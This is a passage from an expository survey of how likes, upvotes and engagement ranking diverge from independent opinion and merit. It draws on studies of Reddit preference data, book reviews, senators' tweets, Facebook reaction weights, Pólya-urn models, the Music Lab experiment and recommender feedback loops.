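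Discarding pairs in which the earlier comment scored higher also removes many comparisons that the earlier comment won on merit. Unless another comment arrives in the same second, the first comment on a post can enter the dataset only as the less preferred of a pair, however good it is. A model might therefore learn to reward features that are common in late comments, such as references to what others have already said, even if they don't make an answer more helpful.

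The rule also does not remove herding or position bias. In *Is sorting method considered during data collection?* (rayhou, 2023), a user asked about comments that Reddit places at the top of a discussion. The dataset's team replied that a later comment with a higher score must have overcome the earlier comment's advantages at some point, even if it benefited from the same advantages afterwards. This argument is good when the earlier comment has built up a lead, but weaker when both are new. Suppose two equally good answers arrive within minutes of each other, and by luck the second gets 12 votes and the first 10. If the site then places the second one higher, more people will see it despite its shorter time on the page, and it may finish well ahead.

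The team recommends training on pairs in which one score is at least twice the other, since a few chance votes are less likely to have decided which score is higher. In a test on cooking questions, a model trained on such pairs, with no more than five from any one post, was more accurate even on many of the closer pairs. But early luck can also produce a large gap, so this filter only reduces the problem.

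The team also says that sorting matters little in practice, partly because models predict these labels about as accurately as they predict labels in a dataset of individual judgements. But predictable labels can still be biased, because a model can also learn to predict a consistent preference for jokes or confident answers. The team acknowledges in the documentation that the preferred comment is not always the more factual one, and that independent voters might have chosen differently. The labels are therefore imperfect evidence of independent preference and weaker evidence of merit.

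### Early and late buyers

An average rating can change over time, even though it does not grow with the number of votes, because the people who buy a product in its first week differ from those who buy it a year later. In *Self-Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, Li and Hitt (2008) found that ratings of books on Amazon tended to start high and then decline. They attribute this to early buyers, who often have a stronger taste for the book and so write reviews that overstate how much later buyers will like it.

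Suppose an author's fans rate a new novel 4.6 stars on average and other readers rate it 3.4. If fans write 80 of the first 100 reviews, the average is 4.36. If they write only 20 of the next 100, those reviews average 3.64 and the overall average falls to 4.00, even though the novel is the same and no reader has changed their mind. Someone who compares it with a rival that came out last week may choose the rival only because nobody but its fans has reviewed it yet.

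The number of earlier reviews may affect ratings separately from the passage of time. Godes and Silva (2012) also studied book reviews, and separated the two effects in *Sequential and Temporal Dynamics of Online Opinion*. Each new review of a book tended to give a lower rating than the one before. But once they controlled for the calendar date and a review's place in the sequence, ratings did not decline with the book's age, and if anything rose. One explanation they offer for the decline from review to review is that as reviews from people with different tastes accumulate, shoppers find it harder to tell whether a book will suit them, so more of them buy the wrong one.

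These explanations call for different corrections. If early buyers are simply keener than later ones, a site can compare products at the same age or give recent ratings more weight. If reviews lead people to choose books that don't suit them, a low recent average partly reflects those poor matches, and giving it more weight would make a good book look worse than it is.

### Immediate and delayed verdicts

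A person may judge an item differently after seeing its consequences. Users often rate a chatbot at the end of a conversation, before they have run the code, sent the letter or followed the medical advice.

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, compared students' ratings of professors with the students' results in later courses at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and gives everyone in a course the same exams. Professors whose students did well in an introductory course tended to get higher ratings, but higher ratings also went with worse results in the more advanced courses that followed. The researchers suggest that students reward professors who help them get good grades now, and give less credit for the deeper understanding they will need later.

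Random assignment makes it unlikely that popular professors simply had weaker students. The study shows that immediate ratings conflict with later grades, which are one measure of merit, but it did not measure what the same students thought of their professors years afterwards. To learn whether users still approve of something after reflection, a site could ask them again after a delay, although those who respond may not be typical of the original voters.

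## Why votes often favour sensational content

Content that is angry, hostile to an opposing group or from an unreliable source can get more likes than the wider public's opinion of it would predict. This claim covers only likes and upvotes, so it is narrower than the common complaint that social media rewards outrage. Replies, shares and clicks are less clear signs of approval, because people may reply to object, share a post to mock it, or click only because the headline intrigued them. Many studies combine these signals with likes, so their results don't always apply to likes alone.

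The claim that votes favour sensational content is also about a gap between votes and opinion. If an angry post gets many likes and most people approve of it, the likes reflect their opinion. Testing the claim therefore requires measuring what people think of the content as well as counting its likes.

### How a divisive post can win

Let s_k be the share of viewers who hold opinion k about a post, and r_k the chance that such a viewer presses the like button. If M people see the post, the expected number of likes is

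$$L = M\sum_k s_k\,r_k$$

Suppose 1,000 people see each of two posts. One is divisive: 10% of viewers like it and 60% dislike it. The other is agreeable: 80% mildly approve of it and nobody dislikes it. Half of the people who like the divisive post upvote it, but only 5% of those who mildly approve of the agreeable one do.

| | Divisive post | Agreeable post |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers who approve | 100 | 800 |
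| Viewers who dislike it | 600 | 0 |
| Indifferent viewers | 300 | 200 |
| Likes | 50 | 40 |

On a site that counts only likes, the divisive post wins even though eight times as many people approve of the other post. It will win whenever its fans are more than eight times as likely to click "like" as the people who mildly approve of the other post. If the site also had a downvote button and a tenth of the people who disliked the divisive post used it, that post's score would fall to −10.

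The example depends on people voting when they feel strongly, as LaunchCast's listeners said they did. It also depends on the site recording only positive votes, as Hacker News does for stories, so the votes don't show how many viewers disliked the item or didn't care about it.

Votes on political posts may favour sensational content for two more reasons. Committed partisans may vote more often than other people, so their tastes count for more. A like can also express allegiance, as when someone likes an attack on the other party to support their own side, without thinking the post is fair or well argued. Getting more people to vote would help with the first problem but not the second.

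### Likes for US senators' tweets

In *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of*, Gordon Heltzel and Kristin Laurin examined 6,135 tweets by US senators and found signs of both problems. Research assistants, who did not know the tweets' like counts, labelled 251 of them as engaging constructively with opponents, for example by describing work with the other party. They labelled 194 as dismissing opponents or their views outright, and the rest as neither. Heltzel's doctoral thesis (2023), on which the article is based, gives separate figures for likes and retweets (reposts to a user's own followers).

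| Tweets | Number | Average likes | Average retweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected in 2018: constructive | 198 | 909 | 285 |
| Collected in 2018: dismissive | 76 | 2,588 | 804 |
| Collected in 2018: neither | 4,726 | 769 | 259 |
| Collected in 2021: constructive | 53 | 1,051 | 172 |
| Collected in 2021: dismissive | 118 | 3,038 | 693 |
| Collected in 2021: neither | 964 | 2,459 | 634 |

Senators' dismissive tweets received almost three times as many likes as constructive ones in both samples. The difference remained when Heltzel used a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of a few very popular tweets, and adjusted for factors including the senator's party and number of followers.

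In the 2021 sample, tweets labelled neither dismissive nor conciliatory got about as many likes as the dismissive ones. Every tweet in the sample mentioned the other side, because Heltzel had searched for such mentions. Tweets about opponents may therefore attract likes unless they are conciliatory.

Heltzel did not know how many people saw each tweet, so some of the difference may come from Twitter's algorithm showing the dismissive tweets more widely.

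Heltzel showed 323 Americans a selection of tweets from the 2021 sample, all by senators from the party each participant favoured. Of the 323, 156 said they frequently liked or retweeted posts by members of Congress, an answer given by only about 7% of the 2,128 people screened. Each participant answered one of three kinds of question about every tweet. The table shows how much higher the constructive tweets scored than the dismissive ones, in standard deviations, so a negative number means that the dismissive tweets scored higher.

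| Question | Frequent reactors | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Do you approve of the tweet's message? | −0.27 | +0.28 |
| How warmly do you feel towards the senator? | −0.26 | −0.08 |
| Would you have liked or retweeted it? | −0.21 | −0.12 |

The frequent reactors preferred dismissive tweets on every measure, so their likes probably reflect their real opinions. They were also more politically extreme than the others. Everyone else approved more of the constructive tweets but said they would be more likely to like or retweet the dismissive ones, so dismissive tweets might still have received more likes and retweets even if far more people had voted.

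Heltzel had not predicted this second result. People may see dismissive tweets doing well and assume their own side expects them to join in, but the study did not test this explanation. Participants also reported what they would have done, which may differ from what they do on Twitter.

The public's preference for constructive tweets was modest. The difference in warmth among the less active participants was small enough to be due to chance, and in several other surveys Heltzel found no clear preference between senators' real constructive and dismissive tweets. The votes exaggerated the appeal of dismissive tweets, but most people did not strongly object to them.

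Another 261 people rated the impression each tweet gave of its author. When Heltzel combined their ratings with the earlier answers, frequent reactors tended to dislike tweets in which a senator seemed to find the other party's views reasonable. Whether a senator seemed to do so made no clear difference to everyone else, but they preferred senators who seemed tolerant, cooperative and rational.

Larger studies of Congress have found similar patterns in likes. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation in Online Congressional Communication* (Kistner, Heseltine and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than five million tweets from 2009 to 2022. Negative and partisan messages received more positive feedback, although other evidence suggested that voters disapprove of them. *Insult Politics in the Age of Social Media* (Motte, 2025), a preliminary paper, compared tweets that the same politician had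 posted in the same week. Rude or disrespectful tweets received about 17% more likes, after adjusting for their topic and how critical they were. Politicians who were already unusually rude gained no extra likes from being rude again.

Motte also found that voters may not punish rudeness as much as their general disapproval suggests. In the week after a representative posted unusually offensive tweets, the share of people intending to vote for them rose by 2.4 percentage points, then returned to normal. Most of the increase came from voters who shared the representative's politics, while strong opponents became less likely to vote for them. Some of the likes may therefore reflect real support from the representative's own side.

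Politicians and other users can also learn from the likes they receive. Researchers quoted in Axios' *Online outrage's feedback loop* (2021) found that these rewards encourage people to express more outrage.

### Hiding who liked a post

If people like posts partly to show others which side they are on, they might behave differently when most people can't see their likes. X (formerly Twitter) made likes private in June 2024. Authors can still see who liked their posts, but other users cannot.

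*Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compared likes on 153,704 posts from 1,045 accounts in the eight weeks before the change and the four weeks after it. Some accounts belonged to people whom users might be embarrassed to be seen supporting, such as politicians, political extremists and sex workers, and others to less sensitive figures, such as actors and singers. The researchers expected the sensitive accounts to gain likes once the risk of embarrassment was gone, but they found no detectable change relative to the other accounts. Likes on the sensitive accounts also did not rise relative to reposts, which remained public.

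This result gives little support to the idea that likes are mainly a public performance, but it does not rule it out. Some users may have stopped liking political posts because the public could no longer see their loyalty, while others started because they no longer risked embarrassment, and these changes would cancel out in the totals. People can also like a post to show allegiance to its author, who still sees the like, or because they enjoy supporting their side in private.

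### Low-quality news on seven platforms

The senators' tweets don't show how much of the difference came from users and how much from Twitter's algorithm. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) compared platforms with different algorithms, using nearly 11 million posts that linked to news sites. The posts, most of them from January 2024, were on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. Fact-checkers, journalists and academics had rated the sites' reliability.

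The researchers compared each user's posts with one another, since people who share unreliable news may also have more followers or write catchier posts. On all seven platforms, a user's posts received more likes and reposts when they linked to less reliable sites. Averaged across the platforms, links to the least reliable sites received about 7% more likes and reposts than links to the most reliable. The researchers found the same pattern when they analysed likes separately from reposts.

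The relationship was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order rather than by predicted engagement. An algorithm that promotes engaging posts therefore cannot be the only cause, and users' own choices probably contribute. But reposts can still bring a post to more people, so the Mastodon result does not directly show how likely each viewer was to like a post.

The data from X also included each post's view count. Among links posted by the same user, those to less reliable sites got more views, but reliability was only a fifth as strongly related to views as to likes and reposts. Extra views are therefore unlikely to explain all of the extra likes and reposts. People who saw the less reliable links were probably also more likely to like or repost them.

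A 7% difference is small compared with the effects of other factors on a post's popularity. It also seems to come more from weak results for well-known newspapers, such as the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, than from unusually strong results for unreliable sites. Paywalls do not explain the pattern, which remained after controlling for them. Perhaps readers had already seen the big newspapers' stories elsewhere, or found them less surprising.

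The study rated websites, not individual articles, and did not measure how sensational each post was. Dull, accurate stories can appear on unreliable sites and alarming ones in good newspapers. People may also write more provocative comments when they link to unreliable sites, and those comments would attract likes regardless of the article's content. The results show that likes are a poor guide to a source's reliability, but are weaker evidence about sensationalism.

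Political agreement had a less consistent effect than reliability. News tended to do better on platforms where most of the news shared its political leaning, whether conservative or liberal. The same article could therefore look like a success on one platform and a failure on another because different people were voting.

### Audits of engagement ranking

Algorithms can add to these differences by choosing which posts people see. Most of the evidence concerns ranking by predicted engagement, a weighted sum of predictions about several kinds of behaviour, of which liking is only one. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds, including retweeting, replying and watching a video. According to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an analysis of the company's published code, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5.

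With these weights, a 1% chance that the user will reply to a post adds 0.135 to its score, more than the 0.05 added by a 10% chance of a like.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of Twitter's ranking on 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated both sets in a random order, without being told which was which. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the algorithm's choices differed from the recent tweets.

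| What participants reported | Difference with the algorithm |
|---|---|
| The author is angry | +0.47 |
| The author is angry (political tweets only) | +0.75 |
| The tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| The author is hostile to political opponents | +0.24 |
| The tweet improves my view of my political opponents | −0.17 |
| I want to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| I want to see tweets like this (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

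In one study, Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected angrier and more hostile tweets than participants would have seen in a feed of recent tweets from the same accounts. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selections overall, but they liked the political tweets it selected less than the recent political tweets. Predicted engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, so the exact figures may not apply to all users.

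Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets, about twenty per person, by whether the person had said they wanted to see more like them. The ten highest-ranked tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than the ten that Twitter had chosen. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

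This downside may be avoidable. Participants could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets were tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, they greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the amount of like-minded content. Both versions chose from only about twenty tweets, half of which came from Twitter's algorithm. A platform could choose from many more, including civil posts by people the user disagrees with.

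A more recent study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that replies may cause more trouble than likes. It examined the feeds of 715 Americans on X in September and October 2024. Participants reported how much they cared about values such as tolerance and tradition, and the researchers measured which values the posts in their feeds expressed. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values, although the accounts people followed generally matched their values.

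*Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, republished by Fast Company Middle East, explains why X's algorithm showed people posts that conflicted with their values. People mostly liked posts that fitted their values but often replied to posts that did not, and the algorithm gave much more weight to replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The mismatch between users' values and the posts they were shown was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, apparently because Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to.

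Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the researchers' own article limits this pattern to replies. Likes were closer to what people valued. But likes can still be a poor guide to public opinion, because the people who like political posts may not be typical.

The study was observational, and X has since changed its algorithm. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told users in August 2026 that X had recently given 15 times more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts. He said this had cut "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke anger) by about a factor of ten, and agreed that angry replies had previously caused people to see more of it.

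### Facebook's reaction weights

A platform has to decide how much each button counts. In 2016, Facebook added five emoji reactions to its like button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports, based on internal documents, that from 2017 Facebook's ranking algorithm counted each of these reactions as five likes. A post with 30 angry reactions would have earned 150 points, compared with 100 for a post with 100 likes.

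Facebook reasoned that posts with many emoji reactions were more engaging. But an angry reaction can mean that the reader objects to the post or is glad someone has reported an injustice. Facebook's formula treated both as reasons to show the post to more people. One employee warned early on that the formula could lead to more controversial than agreeable content, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

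Some critics thought the newspaper's account overemphasized anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the higher weight applied to all five new reactions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". Because both reactions had the same weight, "love" added 25 to 30 times as many points across the site.

These objections show that Facebook did not single out anger for a reward, but the problem remains. A post's rank depends on its own reactions, not on the site's totals, so if a post drew mostly angry reactions, each one still helped it five times as much as a like would have.

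By October 2021, Facebook had reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. This stopped angry reactions from promoting a post, but it also discarded the information that some readers disliked the post. A negative weight would have used that information, at the risk of burying reports that made people angry for good reason.

The number of reactions a post receives also depends on Facebook's other decisions, such as how much news to show. Reactions to posts by 40 news organisations fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to a group of other pages rose, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). The researchers attribute the fall to Facebook showing less news, because people's interest in news had not fallen by a similar amount. Unreliable sources lost the most reactions, then gained the most when Facebook relaxed its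 policy in 2025.

### Where accurate or careful content does well

Sensational content does not always get the most votes. Mosleh and colleagues found that reliable news received far more likes and reposts in total than unreliable news, because people shared much more of it. A list of the most popular stories could therefore consist mainly of reliable news, even if the average link to an unreliable site received slightly more likes and reposts.

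On the left-leaning platforms in the study, politically neutral news sites received at least as many likes and reposts as partisan ones, while on the right-leaning platforms partisan sites received more. But even on the left-leaning platforms, users' links to less reliable sites did better than their links to more reliable ones. A community can therefore favour neutral news without favouring accurate news, and a site's political balance is a poor guide to how carefully it checks its facts.

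In three studies reported in *Partisans neither expect nor receive reputational rewards for sharing falsehoods over truth*, even strongly committed partisans expected more respect for sharing news they believed was accurate. They also expected respect for sharing news that favoured their own party. If likes follow the same pattern, a false story may do well because it supports the users' side, even though they would prefer a true story that supported it equally well.

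Content that attracts attention can also lose people's approval over time. *Incivility Diminishes Interest in What Politicians Have to Say* combined an analysis of Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's Twitter accounts with experiments in which people read civil or uncivil messages. The paper argues that rudeness attracts attention but also moral disapproval, which leaves people less interested in hearing from the politician again. A rude post might therefore get more likes than a polite one but make fewer people want to read the politician's next post.

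## How votes, rankings and contributors shape one another

Votes influence how a site ranks posts, the ranking affects how many people see each post, and those people cast the next votes. An early advantage can therefore grow, whether it came from quality or luck. Authors also see which posts did well and may write more like them.

### How early luck becomes a lasting lead

The simplest model of this loop is the Pólya urn. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The colours stand for two equally good items on a website that start with one vote each. An item's chance of getting the next vote equals its current share of the votes.

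Item A has a 1/2 chance of getting the first new vote. If it does, it has two of the three votes and a 2/3 chance of getting the next one. The chance that A gets both is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that it gets neither is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for an even split.

The possible results are equally likely for any number of new votes, n. Any particular order in which A gets k of them has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so

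$$P(\text{A gets } k \text{ of } n \text{ votes}) = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}\times\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

In the long run, item A's share of the votes is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%, a standard result given in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*. It ends above 90% a tenth of the time and below 10% a tenth of the time, so one of two equally good items ends with more than 90% of the votes in a fifth of cases.

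According to *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025), the first few draws largely determine the long-run share. The first new vote moves A's share from 50% to 67% or 33%, but the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If A gets eight of the first ten new votes, B has about a 3% chance of finishing ahead.

Luck matters less when both items start with more votes. When each starts with ten votes, A's final share is between 30% and 70% about 93% of the time, and it almost never exceeds 90%. This supports Lederrey and West's proposal to hide a product's ratings until it has ten ratings.

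If one item is better, it eventually gets more votes, but its lead is much larger than its quality would justify. Suppose items A and B start with equal votes. Visitors look at each item with probability equal to its share of the votes, and those who look vote for A 10% of the time and for B 8% of the time. With equal exposure, A would get 56% of the votes. But because each vote brings an item more viewers, both vote counts grow exponentially, with B's growth rate 80% of A's. When A's votes have grown 10,000-fold, B's have typically grown by about 10,000^0.8, or 1,600-fold. A then has about six times as many votes, although viewers are only 25% more likely to vote for it.

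Early luck can also keep the worse item ahead for a long time. In this example, B still leads in roughly a quarter of cases after 200 votes and a tenth after 20,000. Sites that rank older items lower, as Reddit and Hacker News do, may push both items off the page before the better one catches up.

A site can weaken the loop by showing some items at random. Suppose the two items are equally good again and a fraction ε of new votes goes to either one with equal probability. If A has a share s of the N votes so far, its expected share after the next vote, s′, satisfies

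$$E[s'] - \tfrac12 = \left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{N+1}\right)\left(s-\tfrac12\right)$$

The lead shrinks a little with every vote, so both shares tend towards 50%. Alves and Rosales (2025), in *Friedman vs. Pólya*, prove a similar result for an urn in which some draws add balls of both colours. The shares approach one half however rare such draws are, but they did so very slowly in simulations where 5% of draws were of this kind. By the formula above, the number of votes must grow about a million-fold to halve the lead when ε = 5%, but only 32-fold when ε = 20%.

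Random exposure also limits how much the loop exaggerates a real difference in quality. If the site chooses at random what to show for 20% of views, the better item in the earlier example settles at about 73% of the votes instead of approaching 100%. However, some visitors then see the worse item when the site could have shown them the better one.

### Parallel worlds in the Music Lab

A real site has only one history, so nobody can see how its votes might have turned out with different early luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several histories at once in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their Music Lab website offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. People could listen to a song, rate it and then download it.

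The researchers randomly assigned some participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others each joined one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world.

In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each participant, so the download counts could cause herding but not position bias. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top.

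In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the independent group. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same number of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has them all. Inequality was greater in the second experiment than in the first.

Success also became harder to predict. A song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, and the variation between worlds was again greater in the second experiment. The experiments do not show how much of this increase came from people seeing the top songs first and how much from the sorted list making popularity more obvious.

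Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among listeners who chose independently. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs varied most in their share of downloads, while songs of middling quality varied most in rank. This fits the finding from Reddit that scores separate the best items from the worst but are unreliable for items of similar quality.

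Participants' tastes therefore made the results less random than the urn's. The researchers expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and many more songs. Music Lab participants could take part only once and could not discuss the songs with one another.

### Recommenders that learn from their own recommendations

A recommender system is trained on user behaviour that its earlier recommendations have influenced. If it promotes a film widely and many people watch it, the new data make the film look like what people wanted all along.

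Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated this loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), with 100 users and ten new items per round. In each round, every user chose one item, based on how much they expected to enjoy it and how high the system had ranked it. Four recommenders respectively used overall popularity, the items' content, the choices of a user's social contacts, and matrix factorisation. The simulation also included a random recommender and an ideal one based on each user's true tastes, for comparison.

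The researchers measured how similar two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If each has chosen ten items and five are the same, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers looked for overlap beyond what the ideal recommender produced.

When the researchers trained the systems only once, similar users' choices became slightly too alike, but the effect faded. When they retrained the systems every round, users' choices kept becoming more alike, but users did not enjoy them proportionately more. Users who benefited least from the recommendations had generally moved closest to their nearest neighbour's choices. In a preliminary test, reweighting the training data reduced the excess overlap and increased enjoyment.

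The simulation may understate the benefits of recommendations. Its users already knew, on average, 98% of how much they would enjoy an item before choosing it, so recommendations could add little information. People who know less about what is available probably have more to gain.

Chaney and colleagues modelled choices, while *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) modelled ratings. The study started from a million real MovieLens ratings by 6,040 people and simulated 20 further rounds. In each round, a program picked films that users might accept from their recommendations, made up ratings for them and added the ratings to the users' profiles. The researchers then retrained the recommender.

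With all three algorithms they tested, the recommended films became more popular on average. The recommendations also included fewer different films, most clearly with a form of matrix factorisation. Men's and women's profiles became more alike. Women had supplied a quarter of the original ratings, and their profiles changed more than men's, moving towards the mix of genres in the data as a whole. The researchers stress that these changes were in the system's estimates of people's tastes, not in the tastes themselves.

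The simulation probably exaggerates how alike profiles would become. It based each rating on the user's usual ratings, the film's average and chance, but not on how well the film suited that user. A real user who disliked a popular action film could give it one star, and the recommender could learn from that. The simulated users also could not find films outside their recommendations.

Recent simulations suggest that the effects vary between markets. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used purchase histories from Amazon and listening histories from the music site Last.fm to simulate two years of choices with eight recommenders, each retrained monthly. They varied the share of choices that users made from the recommendations, from none to all.

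| Outcome | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Variety in each person's choices over time | Fell | Fell |
| Concentration on popular items as users relied more on recommendations | Generally rose; with one recommender, the Gini coefficient went from 0.71 to 0.95 | Changed little |
| Overlap between users as they relied more on recommendations | More than doubled with three recommenders | Rose by at most 15% |

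Individual variety fell at every level of reliance on recommendations, so recommendations were not the only cause. When simulated users chose for themselves, they picked mostly from popular items and their own past choices, which also creates a feedback loop. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) also found that purchases in online retail became more concentrated, while how alike users became depended on the recommender.

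Evidence from live systems doesn't support a general rule that recommenders make everyone's choices more alike. According to a review by Barlacchi and colleagues, recommendations broadened individual choices while concentrating overall demand in some experiments, and narrowed individual choices in others. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment, describes how the feedback loop can also correct errors. An intervention can make the system collect fresh data about users, which helps it revise mistaken estimates of what they like.

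### When people with extreme views vote more

The urn treats all voters as alike. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, model a news feed where people with extreme views vote more often. Each user has an opinion about an uncertain fact, such as the benefits of a vaccine. Users' opinions and the claims in articles both follow bell curves centred on the truth. The loop then has four steps:

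1. A user clicks on an article. Most users prefer articles from their own side, and articles near the top get more clicks.
2. After reading it, the user may "highlight" the article, which means liking or sharing it, but only if its claim is close to their own opinion.
3. The article gets one point for the click and η more points for a highlight.
4. The platform ranks the articles by points and shows them to the next user.

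In the simplest version, a user at the centre of opinion never highlights anything. A user one standard deviation away is willing to highlight a suitable article 39% of the time, and a user two standard deviations away 86% of the time. After many users, the share of clicks that go to articles making claim y is roughly proportional to

$$\bigl(1+\eta\,\mu_H(y)\bigr)\,f(y)$$

where f(y) is how common such articles are and μ_H(y) is how often users would highlight them if ranking played no part.

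Suppose a feed has equal numbers of moderate and extreme articles, with highlighting rates of 2% and 10%. If highlights earn no points (η = 0), each kind gets half the clicks. If a highlight earns 20 points, their weights are 1 + 20 × 0.02 = 1.4 and 1 + 20 × 0.10 = 3, so the extreme articles get 68% of the clicks.

Giving highlights more weight therefore increases engagement, measured as clicks plus highlights. But it also increases misinformation (how far the articles people read are from the truth, on average) and polarisation (how far apart the two sides' articles are). In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased average misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8. Germano and colleagues propose taxing platforms for each highlight, to give them a reason to choose a lower weight.

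The trade-off disappears if people with moderate and extreme views are equally willing to highlight articles. Giving highlights more weight then still increases engagement, but it reduces misinformation and polarisation because most users' opinions lie near the truth. In this model, the harm comes from selection bias among voters, which the ranking amplifies. The reduction in misinformation also depends on the crowd being right on average. If most people shared a false belief, their highlights would promote it.

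To test the model, the researchers used Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" update of January 2018, which gave shares and reactions more weight. They compared survey answers from before and after the update:

- In Italy, people who used the internet to form political opinions became about 5 percentage points more likely to place themselves outside the moderate centre, relative to other people. The average before the update was 36%.
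- In the United States, Facebook users became 4 to 7 points more likely to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, relative to users of other social media. The average before the update was 19%.

Hostility between supporters of different Italian parties also rose, by about 0.12 standard deviations according to the detailed results, although the text says 0.9.

These changes fit the model, but they do not isolate the effect of likes, because the update also gave shares more weight and reduced the weight of interactions between people who were not friends. The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook specifically.

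Germano and colleagues also discuss two experiments from the 2020 US election campaign. One replaced Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one, and the other removed reshared posts. Both changed what people saw, but neither found a significant change in political attitudes. Germano and colleagues suggest that three months may have been too short, and that changing the feeds of a few users may miss effects that appear when everyone's feed changes.

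### How authors respond to votes

The loop also affects what people write. De Pasquale and colleagues note that creators move towards topics and formats known to attract engagement, including emotional and sensational ones.

Brady and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect in moral outrage. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, they used software to check 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people for outrage. Users who got more likes and retweets when they expressed outrage were more likely to express it in later tweets. The average effect was small. The Swaddle's *How retweets and likes on social media reward moral outrage* reports that a doubling of likes and retweets was associated with a 2% to 3% increase in outrage.

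A dramatic political event could make people both angrier and more likely to reward anger, which would produce the same pattern without any learning. The researchers therefore also ran controlled experiments on simulated versions of Twitter, and these pointed to the same conclusion. They found that people with politically moderate networks were especially sensitive to feedback, as the British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* reports. In more extreme networks, outrage was already common. The study of real tweets combined likes with retweets, so it does not show the effect of likes alone.

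Cheng and colleagues found that downvotes encourage bad writing. They studied 42 million comments and 140 million votes on four sites: CNN, Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop. They trained a model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its text alone, and used the prediction as a measure of writing quality. They then paired comments of equal predicted quality, written by users with similar records, where one comment had a high share of upvotes and the other a low share.

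Authors who received bad votes wrote worse over their next three comments, while good votes had no consistent effect on quality. Both groups wrote more often, by about 30% after bad votes and 20% after good ones. Authors who received no votes wrote about 15% less often. Those who had received bad votes also downvoted other people more during the following week.

The community's view of an author also changed after a badly received comment. On CNN, the share of upvotes on the author's later comments in the same discussion was 48 percentage points lower than a model predicted from the text. Some of this gap may come from faults in the comments that the model could not detect.

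The same weakness affects the main comparison, because the researchers did not assign the votes at random. A comment may have drawn downvotes because its author was starting a quarrel, and that quarrel could explain the worse comments that followed. The model could easily miss this. Cheng and colleagues point out that the decline also appeared in other discussions, so quarrels confined to one discussion cannot fully explain it. But an author's week-long bad mood could still produce this pattern.

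### The dispute over downvotes

One of the creators of Memegen, a site where Google employees share and vote on jokes about the company, calls adding downvotes "my single greatest mistake". McMillen (2021) argues in *Downvotes & Dislikes Considered Harmful* that downvotes let a small group bury posts, sometimes because of who wrote them.

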